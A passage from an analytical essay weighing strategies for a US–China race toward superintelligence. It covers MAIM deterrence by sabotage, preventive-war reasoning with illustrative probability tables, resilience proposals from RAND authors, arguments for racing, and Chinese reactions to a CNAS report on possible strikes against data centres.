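Multiplying them (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives his probability of about 25% for "descriptive MAIM", the prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. "Normative MAIM" is the recommendation to try to bring this situation about, because the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under the continuing threat. A person could accept either one without the other. For example, they might expect China to sabotage American AI and want to prevent it, or they might welcome a balance of sabotage but doubt that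 it will come about.

Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China acts and delays the American programme by at least six months, because his second claim includes the delay. He also uses his 25% figure for the chance of such a delay, which is too low on his own definitions. In the remaining cases, about 17% (42% minus 25%), China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, and these are the most likely to end in war. The estimates also leave out MAIM at its most successful, in which the United States never starts a bid and China has no reason to attack.

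Whether the United States backed down might depend on what China did with its own AI. If China kept building while it sabotaged American projects, Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate. If China offered to limit its own development in return, the United States could accept a joint slowdown and present it as a response to its own worries about safety.

Delaney judges the recommendation by comparing a war that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not try to stop. He gives no values for these outcomes, but made-up ones can illustrate the comparison. Suppose someone values a future shared with China at 60, one led by the United States at 100, and both nuclear war and uncontrolled AI at zero. Suppose also that developers have an 80% chance of making superintelligence safe with extra time and a 40% chance in a race. The slowdown is then worth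 48 and the race 40. If MAIM leads either to the slowdown or to nuclear war, this person should prefer MAIM to the race only if the chance of nuclear war is below one in six. Someone with the same values who thought extra time would make little difference to safety would prefer the race even if MAIM carried no risk of war.

### Whether anyone would carry it out

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), was the first detailed criticism of the proposal. It appeared eight days after the launch and challenged the proposal on several grounds. In a later essay, Mazarr questioned the threat's credibility, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

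Wildeford and Delaney add that the target could deter the sabotage. They read the 2018 US nuclear posture review as implying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Delaney notes that American commanders might not be able to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

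Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is an easy target. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would slow down the state racing for dominance.

This partly answers the doubt about capability, because a saboteur could delay one leading project without hitting hundreds of targets. It does much less to show that China would dare to try. To show that a vague threat can work, Hendrycks and Khoja mention that American generals have suggested they might respond with nuclear force to a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has taken down the American power grid. But the same threat would also protect the power supply of data centres, and perhaps the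 data centres themselves. If it has kept foreign hackers from crippling the grid, it could keep them from crippling the AI programme. China could still credibly threaten theft and small, deniable interference, but a threat to destroy the programme is much harder to believe.

The United States could also reject the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney describe how it could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination on red lines. An unnamed defender of MAIM, commenting under their article, agreed that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible but destabilising way for a state to subvert the regime.

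### Where the line falls

A rival that threatens sabotage has to tie the threat to something the racer does. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which the United States approaches superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks's usual example of a red line is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. He expects a recursion to last months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

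David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as anyone could draw the line. If the recursion went faster than expected, the saboteur would have almost no time to act. But an earlier line is hard to define. AI abilities tend to improve together, so training a model to program better usually makes it better at AI research too. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and further training or better tools can make a finished model much more capable. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, which is the central objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

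Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to make the threat. He thinks they could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be more provocative.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence by most projections, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. Laws often rely on deliberately vague words such as "reasonable", and people still obey them. Delaney notes that nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

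They are right that a vague line can deter, but enforcing it is the harder problem. A NATO commander can at least see the jet, whereas Chinese leaders would have to decide when AI-assisted research had become fully autonomous, and their own advisers might disagree. If coding agents already mark the early stages of an intelligence explosion, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, American companies are approaching the line gradually, and there is no obvious day to attack. Vagueness may make Washington more cautious, but it could also leave Beijing unsure until it is too late, or lead it to attack too soon.

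This circularity is less of a problem than Abecassis suggests, at least for now. Lax security at American companies lets spies learn a good deal, so China could base its first threats on espionage and then demand inspections. This approach would stop working if the companies greatly improved their security, which they have other good reasons to do.

### Delay or denial

Even a believable threat may not persuade a state to stop racing. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its programme loses roughly what it would lose to a successful attack, so it may as well carry on. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM relies mostly on denial, which strategists usually consider more stable, but he doubts that sabotage can do more than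 delay a rival.

Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to a government, a sabotaged bid is worth nothing, and the government spends 10 either way. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the government can expect 100(1 − *s*) − 10 from going ahead. How reliable sabotage must be to deter the bid depends on what the government would have if it held back and whether successful sabotage comes with further punishment.

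| Value of holding back | Extra punishment | Deterred if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 90% |
| 0 | 100 | 45% |
| 40 | none | 50% |
| 40 | 100 | 25% |

The top row shows the case Rehman and colleagues describe, in which the threat would deter only if sabotage were nearly certain to work. Punishment lowers the required chance of success but makes war more likely. The required chance also falls if the government can keep something worthwhile by holding back, such as AI that does not alarm its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on this alternative, because they want the threat to apply to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that states choose safer ones.

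They also say that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government, they argue, would have to divert resources to protecting its project, and if it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This is a weak defence of deterrence, because by then the threat would have failed. The next steps would probably be higher on the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greater.

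Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that a rival need only keep the gap small would be a better reply to the point about delay. Sabotage that delayed the United States by six months might be enough, as long as China kept working in the meantime. But this threat need not stop the race. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen even unrestricted sabotage or missile strikes halt AI development in a game. A few games are weak evidence, but they suggest that sabotage might be better at preventing either side from winning than at persuading them to hold back.

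### A hair trigger

RAND's most serious criticism is that MAIM would make war more likely. Rehman and colleagues expected each side to watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because neither could be sure when the other was close to success. They also pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence could block any later attack, which gives the saboteur a reason to attack early.

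Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments would misread each other and fear sudden breakthroughs even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that the proposed measures would reduce the danger by making responses more predictable.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the United States could race safely if nobody mentioned sabotage, but it is less convincing as a defence of making sabotage official policy. A government that announces such a policy has to plan attacks, gain access to its rival's systems in advance and keep its forces ready, and the rival may discover these preparations and mistake them for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The United States and China could therefore slip into the more dangerous form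 without agreeing on anything, whereas the safer form would require a good deal of cooperation despite their distrust of each other.

Barnett and Scher call the wider situation a "Threat of Sabotage" regime. They say it could be stable only if a state can detect and stop a forbidden project within the breakout time, which is how long its rival would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Suppose breakout takes six months and China needs three months to detect it. China would then have just enough time to try three kinds of sabotage for a month each. If breakout took four months, it would have time for only one. A state can therefore escalate gradually, which makes MAIM less dangerous, only if AI advances slowly enough.

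Governments could improve the timing in two ways. They could watch each other more closely, as they did under the Treaty on Open Skies, which let members make reconnaissance flights over one another's territory. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher warn that the regime might still become less effective over time. Each act of sabotage can teach the victim how to defend against the next, until few methods still work.

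They rate the risk of war as high both under a threat of sabotage and in an American national project to win the race. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in the race but medium under a threat of sabotage, because AI would develop more slowly. On their view, MAIM would mainly provide extra time for safety and would do little to prevent war. Critics at RAND have since looked for other ways to get stability. Mazarr's essay favours restraint and resilience, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making AI programmes harder to knock out.

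### Competing below the line

MAIM leaves room for the United States to compete in AI. Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, along with keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive. The article in TIME recommends more American chipmaking, partly because dependence on Taiwan is a weakness. The United States could still build better models, sell them and use them in its armed forces. If the theory is right, however, it could not turn its lead into a monopoly on superintelligence, because rivals would probably sabotage the attempt. Such a bid would waste most of the money spent on it and risk the advantages that the United States could otherwise keep.

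Some Americans would see accepting MAIM as a major sacrifice. Wildeford and Delaney observe that it would mean preserving the present balance of power and giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

Competition below the line could also weaken the deterrent. If the United States and China both stopped just short of fully automated research, each might be able to cross the line within months, and each would have reason to fear a sudden dash by the other. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues later proposed a treaty to halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe uses of AI alone. An earlier line would give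 a saboteur more warning, but it would also rule out much of the competition that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to win.

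## The case that an attack is unlikely and resilience is the better answer

Burdette and Demelash think that a government with a motive to attack during a race for AGI would probably not act on it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places them at the low end of the range of views on how likely preventive conflict over AI is, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

### Four variables

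According to Burdette and Demelash, a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to expose it to a hostile rival and believes that using force to stop the shift is worthwhile. They break these conditions down into four variables.

One factor is the size, speed and duration of the shift in power. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, explains that if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach each milestone so close together that the leader won't have time to remake the world order before the others catch up.

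The decision to attack also depends on whether force would prevent the attacker's decline, or at least postpone it long enough to be useful. Leaders would also have to consider the harm their own country would suffer, which in a war against the United States could include nuclear retaliation. Burdette and Demelash can imagine leaders gambling on war if they both expect AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and believe they can use force without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway.

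The last variable is whether conflict seems inevitable, either as a future war or as intolerable demands from the stronger rival. In the earlier example of a prize worth 1,000, the United States was certain to exploit AGI. Suppose instead that it might hold back and let China keep half of the remaining 900. If it held back, waiting would be worth 550 to China, with 100 this year and 450 later. The table shows how likely exploitation must seem before attacking is better than waiting.

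| Cost of war to each side (C) | Attack now | Wait, and the US exploits AGI | Wait, and the US holds back | Chance of exploitation above which attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 470 | 160 | 550 | about 21% |
| 200 | 300 | 100 | 550 | about 56% |
| 350 | 150 | 100 | 550 | about 89% |

Patell and Guest list three claims a rival might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If Beijing gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and each of the others a 50% chance if the earlier ones were true, it would put the danger at one in eight, which is below every threshold in the table. A rival might also expect the American lead to be temporary, in which case it would need reassurance only until it caught up.

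### Three scenarios and two findings

Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how the pressure to attack might turn into war. Their main finding is that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than one to prevent such a monopoly. A Chinese attack on an American bid would be meant to prevent a monopoly, so it would be the less likely kind.

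The four variables may explain the difference. A state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, whereas a state that is behind has to guess. AGI might also make the leader's attack more effective and the victim's retaliation less dangerous.

These findings are structured judgements rather than measured probabilities, because no state has ever watched a rival approach AGI and there are no past cases to count. A scenario can show how a war might start, but not how likely that is. "Low" is also vague, since one reader may take it to mean a 0.1% chance and another a 5% chance.

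The main finding is about war, which leaves out much of what China might do. The abstract of another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, describes the risk of war as "low", but its comparison of motives covers preventive attacks, a broader category. China could sabotage American data centres without either country going to war, so Delaney's high estimates for Chinese interference are compatible with a low probability of war.

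### The beliefs that would raise the odds

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first-mover advantage to last.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises that offer some support for this case. Participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises dealt with American policy, so they cannot show what Beijing would do, but they suggest that people facing the same events will give different advice depending on what they believe about AGI.

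Clark warns that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims to investors.

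RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

### How to discourage an attack

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that war requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. Hostility between governments has always been common, but wars between states are rare, particularly since 1945. He sees no reason to expect deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

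He also thinks China may not want to attack. Beijing could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy something China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

If China is tempted to attack, Mueller thinks the United States could discourage it by protecting its AI industry with better defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and enough spare capacity to recover. Most of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also includes attacks on China's offensive capabilities in this approach, but warns that they could trigger a major war.

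Threatening to retaliate may be cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But a threat to damage only Chinese AI in return might fail, because a country losing the race might welcome an exchange that set both programmes back. Harsher threats are believable as a response to a large missile attack but less so as a response to a corrupted training run, and they would do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain unidentified.

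The third approach is to make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being more open about American plans. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. He warns that reassurance works slowly, because foreign governments pay more attention to what a country does than to what it says, and tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

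Defences alone would not deter a low-cost attack. In the earlier example with C at 30, China got 520 if sabotage succeeded, before subtracting the cost of the operation, and 160 if it waited, so success was worth 360. An operation that cost 10 would be worth trying with only a 3% chance of success. If likely reprisals raised the expected cost to 180, the chance of success would have to exceed 50%. Good defences would still limit the damage, but deterrence would depend heavily on whether the United States could identify the attacker. Mueller considers better ways of tracing attacks plainly desirable and notes that an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much.

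Mueller also favours resilience because spare data centres and better computer security do little to threaten anyone. That reasoning works for most military threats, but not when a rival fears AGI itself. Such a rival would be more alarmed by a project it could no longer stop than by one it could. It might attack before the defences were finished, or conclude that only a much larger attack would work. Mueller acknowledges part of this problem when he says that a country cannot take full advantage of both protecting itself and reassuring rivals by staying vulnerable.

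### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's essay of February 2026 proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. It rests on his prediction that superintelligence will come unevenly and in many small steps, over a longer period than many advocates of MAIM expect. AI may become superhuman in some fields while making slower progress in biology or strategic decision-making, where cause and effect are harder to untangle. Discoveries would still need testing, and new weapons would still have to be manufactured. If he is right, there will be no single moment when the United States can impose its will on China, so China will not be forced to choose between attacking and submitting.

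On Powell's theory, such a gradual shift is also less likely to cause a war. Mazarr thinks both countries will probably face a different kind of danger, from terrorists who use AI to make pathogens, criminals who attack infrastructure and AI systems that cause harm on their own. Bombing the other side's data centres would solve few of these problems. His strategy has four elements:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They also cooperate against dangers they both fear, and Washington avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.
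- The United States learns as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and gets better at detecting accidents and tracing attacks.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry and the rest of society resilient, with dispersed and well-defended AI infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, and plans for keeping essential services going during a disruption.

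Mazarr considers resilience the most important of these. Much of it would be worth having even if China never considered an attack, since a power grid that can survive Chinese hackers can also survive criminal ones.

The promise not to attack is harder to rely on. Mazarr concedes there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem alone, and Patell and Guest explain why a related promise, not to use AI to threaten a rival's survival, would be hard to believe. Besides the basic commitment problem, a sincere government could change its mind or lose office. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to gain from it. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes much easier when the rival is unsure of American power and intentions. But the promise would be weakest when American dominance looks certain and close, which is the situation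 that most frightens Beijing.

Even so, if Burdette and Demelash are right that the leader is more likely to attack, a mutual promise would address the greater danger, an American attack, which a Chinese promise alone would not.

Some of the four elements also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal and disperse its AI infrastructure but also to know what China is doing. If both countries hid their programmes, each would know less about the other. Openness has risks too, because civilian and military AI are so similar that, as Vaynman and Volpe argue, inspectors might have to see military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

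American resilience would mainly make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed. China's motive to attack depends more on how vulnerable it feels, so a stable balance would require China to become resilient too. Washington would have to accept Chinese measures, such as better-protected missiles and computer networks, that made American AI less useful for coercion. Mazarr says each side should be confident that the other could not suddenly dominate it, which is incompatible with a bid for AGI dominance.

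### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply a similar idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026. They want the United States to be able to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, even if China makes rapid military gains. The strategy draws on developments that made the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry more stable.

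Under a resilience strategy, the United States would make its AI industry better able to withstand attacks, so that they were less tempting and did less to interrupt progress. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons changed. These countermeasures matter because much of the case for racing depends on the fear that coming second would be fatal. If the United States could hold off a rival that reached AGI first, it would have less need to win by any means.

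Frelinger and Mueller give priority to avoiding disaster and keeping as many options open as possible, rather than to winning the race or slowing it down. According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), one of their objections to the usual case for racing is that it relies on many assumptions at once, including that the disruption to society will be manageable. Each may be plausible, but at least one could easily be wrong. If there were five independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance of all five being right would be only about a third.

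Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive strategy. On this view, a country that reached AGI first but could not cope with the consequences might lose to a better-prepared country that reached it later.

These arguments do not justify racing. Frelinger and Mueller say that an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, "poses serious national security risks for the United States". Mueller's chapter adds that racing hard may make it more difficult to reassure a rival. Burdette and Demelash find that war is unlikely, but they say that an attack would be more likely if AGI were expected to be decisive, fast and lasting. Beijing would see a crash programme as a sign that Washington expects exactly that, so advocates of such a programme cannot simply rely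 on their finding.

### A small chance of a very large war

Even a small chance of war between nuclear powers matters. A 1% chance each year amounts to about 10% over ten years. If an AI race raised the yearly chance to 3%, which many people would still call low, the ten-year chance would be about 26%. That increase could easily outweigh the benefits of racing, depending on how bad the war would be and what would happen without a race.

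The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* makes a similar point about uncertainty. Someone who knew nothing about how powerful AI would affect the risk of nuclear war might think it equally likely to make the risk ten times higher or ten times lower. If the starting risk is 1% a year, the two outcomes are 10% and 0.1%, and their average is just over 5%, about five times the starting risk.

Burdette and Demelash could accept this arithmetic, since they do not say that a small risk is unimportant. But the arithmetic means that their main finding is not enough to decide whether the United States should race. That decision depends on how much racing adds to the danger compared with the alternatives. Holding back could also carry a risk of war, for example if China gained a large lead and became more aggressive.

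### If AGI does not arrive gradually

Mazarr's confidence depends on his assumption that AI will advance gradually. He accepts that his view of the danger could change if the path to superintelligence had a single profound threshold. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Those experts may be wrong, but their answers show that many in the field consider rapid change plausible.

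Uneven progress may not reassure rivals either. Mazarr is probably right that no country will suddenly lead in everything, but a lead in the few abilities that threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent would be enough to frighten it. An American system that could find every Chinese missile submarine would frighten Beijing even if it were mediocre at biology.

Progress that looks gradual to an AI company could look sudden to outsiders. If the company kept its best models secret for a year, Chinese officials might learn of several small advances all at once.

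Mazarr thinks his strategy would still absorb some of the shock if AI developed faster. Dispersed data centres and robust power supplies would remain useful. But they take time to build, and Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces. If it came sooner and spread faster, the United States might have only half-built defences and little more than promises to offer a frightened rival.

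## The case for pressing ahead, and the risk that the leader attacks first

If AGI might arrive before American defences are ready, one response is to speed up and get through the dangerous period sooner. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes an early version of this case. He wanted the American lead to be secure as well as large, so that China could not steal the models and catch up. On this view, a close race is the most dangerous kind because both governments feel that a few months could decide the outcome.

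### Whether a bigger lead is safer

A lead in AI protects data centres only after it has produced something that can stop an attack, such as much better network security or missile defence. CNAS's warning that a state has to convert AGI into power applies here too. Until then, American data centres are about as easy to hit as before, while China can react to the lead as soon as it notices it. A growing lead would therefore probably make China unwilling to wait before it made China less able to attack.

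In the earlier example of a prize worth 1,000, with C at 30, China attacked because its chance of winning a war was about to drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Suppose that most of the drop has already happened and its chance today is only 0.15. Attacking now would bring it 120 and waiting would still bring 160, so it waits, as it would at any chance below 0.19. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a large enough lead is safe once the United States has it. But to get that lead, the United States would have to start from a point where China's chance is something like 0.5, and the drop still to come would tempt China to attack.

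Moving faster would shorten the period of danger. If the chance of attack is 1% a month, the total risk is about 21% over two years but only about 6% over six months. The gain disappears if the monthly chance rises to 4%, and Powell's theory implies that it would rise, because the rival would lose the same amount of power in fewer, larger steps. Supporters of racing could reply that governments are slow, and that Beijing might not be able to notice the danger, agree on what it meant and prepare an attack within six months. This argument is reasonable for missile attacks but weaker for sabotage, since hackers can gain access to a network years before anyone orders them to use it.

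### Whether clarity calms the losing side

Sarah Kreps favors going faster for a different reason: to shorten the period when nobody knows what rivals have. She calls this period the "pre-AGI zone" in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state takes precautions and another, unable to tell whether they are defensive, assumes the worst. She blames this kind of uncertainty for the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She thinks AI makes the problem worse because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, which are harder to count than missiles.

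Kreps also expects AGI to help keep the peace. She sees it mainly as a forecasting tool that could help a president predict the economic blowback from sanctions or how an adversary was likely to interpret a military move. Governments and companies would run their own simulations but agree on how to test them and present the results. Rivals whose forecasts roughly matched would be less likely to start a war that neither wanted. She concedes that leaders might trust such systems too much, and that errors could build up over a chain of decisions.

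All this requires moderate transparency. Rivals would need published test results and some idea of how much computing power each project used, but they would not need to see each other's code. Kreps admits that a state that opened up could lose out to one that stayed secret, and that China might prefer secrecy. She suggests small steps that each side can verify.

Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so even a race that halved the wait would leave seven years or more of uncertainty. In the same collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the uncertainty will end soon anyway, and racing would shorten it by less than Kreps hopes.

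Clear information calms a government that has overestimated the danger but alarms one that has underestimated it. With C at 30, China attacks if it thinks the chance of a steep fall in its power is above about 14%. If it puts the chance at 30%, it attacks, and learning the truth first would stop it 70% of the time, assuming its estimate was sound. If it puts the chance at 10%, it waits, and learning the truth would make it attack 10% of the time. If Chinese leaders are as inclined to dismiss superintelligence as Rendall and colleagues suspect, they are more like the government that waits, and clearer information could make an attack more likely.

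The Cuban missile crisis only partly fits Kreps's account. The two superpowers misjudged each other, but the crisis began when American reconnaissance photographs clearly showed Soviet missiles on the island.

Clarity about what AGI can do would help most if Fearon is right that AGI cannot overcome a nuclear deterrent, because Beijing would then learn that it had less to fear. But Washington would also learn that it had less to fear from a Chinese AGI, and so would have less reason to race.

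### If China leads instead

Many supporters of racing think restraint would only put China in front. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say the United States, China and others are investing so much in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. If that is right, China would still have the same incentive after an American pause. There would still be a bid for dominance and a danger of war, but China would be making the bid and the United States would be the frightened party.

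The danger would not be quite the same, though, because an American government that had fallen behind could choose not to start a preventive war, whereas when the United States leads, that decision belongs to Beijing. But the United States would then have to live with whatever China did with its lead, which is the outcome supporters of racing fear most. How likely that is depends on whether China would bid for dominance at all, which CNAS's account of Chinese AI policy leaves in doubt. It also depends on what restraint means, since a country could forgo a dash for superintelligence and still stay close enough to catch up.

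One defence of racing is that the United States could not tolerate a Chinese bid for AGI dominance. This undermines the claim that China would not dare to attack, because it rests on a prediction about how a nuclear-armed state would react to a rival close to AGI. If the United States might use force against Chinese data centres, as some American analysts now openly discuss, China might use force against American ones for the same reason.

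### The United States as the attacker

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. He assumes, but does not predict, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what choices Washington and Beijing would face. He divides the future into four phases. For each phase, the table adds the reasons for attacking that one would expect from the theory of preventive war.

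| Phase | Why the state behind might attack | Why the state ahead might attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both are pursuing AGI | To slow the leader cheaply | To slow the pursuer cheaply |
| One is on the cusp of AGI | To stop it from succeeding | To disable forces that could stop it |
| One has AGI | To act before the gap widens | To keep its monopoly |
| Both have AGI | To avoid falling behind again | To stop the other from overtaking it |

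Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe. A government might then believe that its rival was about to build AGI when the rival was still years away or already had it.

One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that American policymakers use a simulated crisis to work out when and how they might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Predd and colleagues have already run simulated AGI crises at RAND. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

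The recommendation is about stopping China from developing AGI, not specifically from developing it first, so it would apply if the United States were about to lose the race or if it had won and wanted to keep AGI to itself. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely than one to avoid losing the race.

### What the headlines made of it

The exercise would have to consider force, which Stokes discusses. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, quotes him on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes adds that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the label fits whichever country is behind, which at present is China. Stokes is much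 more wary of bombing, and *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

He gave more practical detail at an online event in early September. According to Yam News's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese report, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were necessary. The measures he discussed ranged from diplomacy and espionage to physical strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. He acknowledged that such action could set off a full-scale war with China. The arms analyst William Hartung, who works for a watchdog group called the Project on Government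 Oversight, said that attacking data centres over what China might use them for would be extremely reckless.

Stokes wants officials to rehearse a decision and gather the intelligence it would require. He treats bombing China as one option they might face, and does not recommend it. Some headlines presented that option as a proposal. One was the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. A week later, the title of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described a "mad proposal" that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. Wilkins's "time to consider" is closer to what Stokes said.

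The headlines had some basis, however. An analyst who asks the Pentagon to work out what would justify a strike is asking it to start planning one. Governments plan for many wars they hope never to fight, but a rival that learns of the plan cannot be sure it is for one of those wars.

### The reaction in China

The sharpest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-owned newspaper *Global Times* who still has a large following online. Hu (2026), in *若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then targets in the United States. He suggested using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, at a few hundred million yuan each. He also wanted China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

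Hu wrote as a private citizen and said that officials in both countries avoid discussing such showdowns in public. He insisted that he wanted to prevent a war. He argued that Washington might gamble on a strike if it had no other way to stop China from overtaking it and expected no military response, so China should make sure Washington expects one. This is the theory of preventive war with the United States as the declining state. His remedy is also hazardous because of the problem Delaney raised, that American commanders watching a Chinese missile approach might not know its warhead was conventional.

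Other responses were calmer. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on 华侨网, a Chinese-language site for readers in Canada, noted that a think-tank report is not a US government decision but added that such public talk poisons the atmosphere. *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese video report featuring Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, appears from its headline to treat the talk as a sign of American anxiety.

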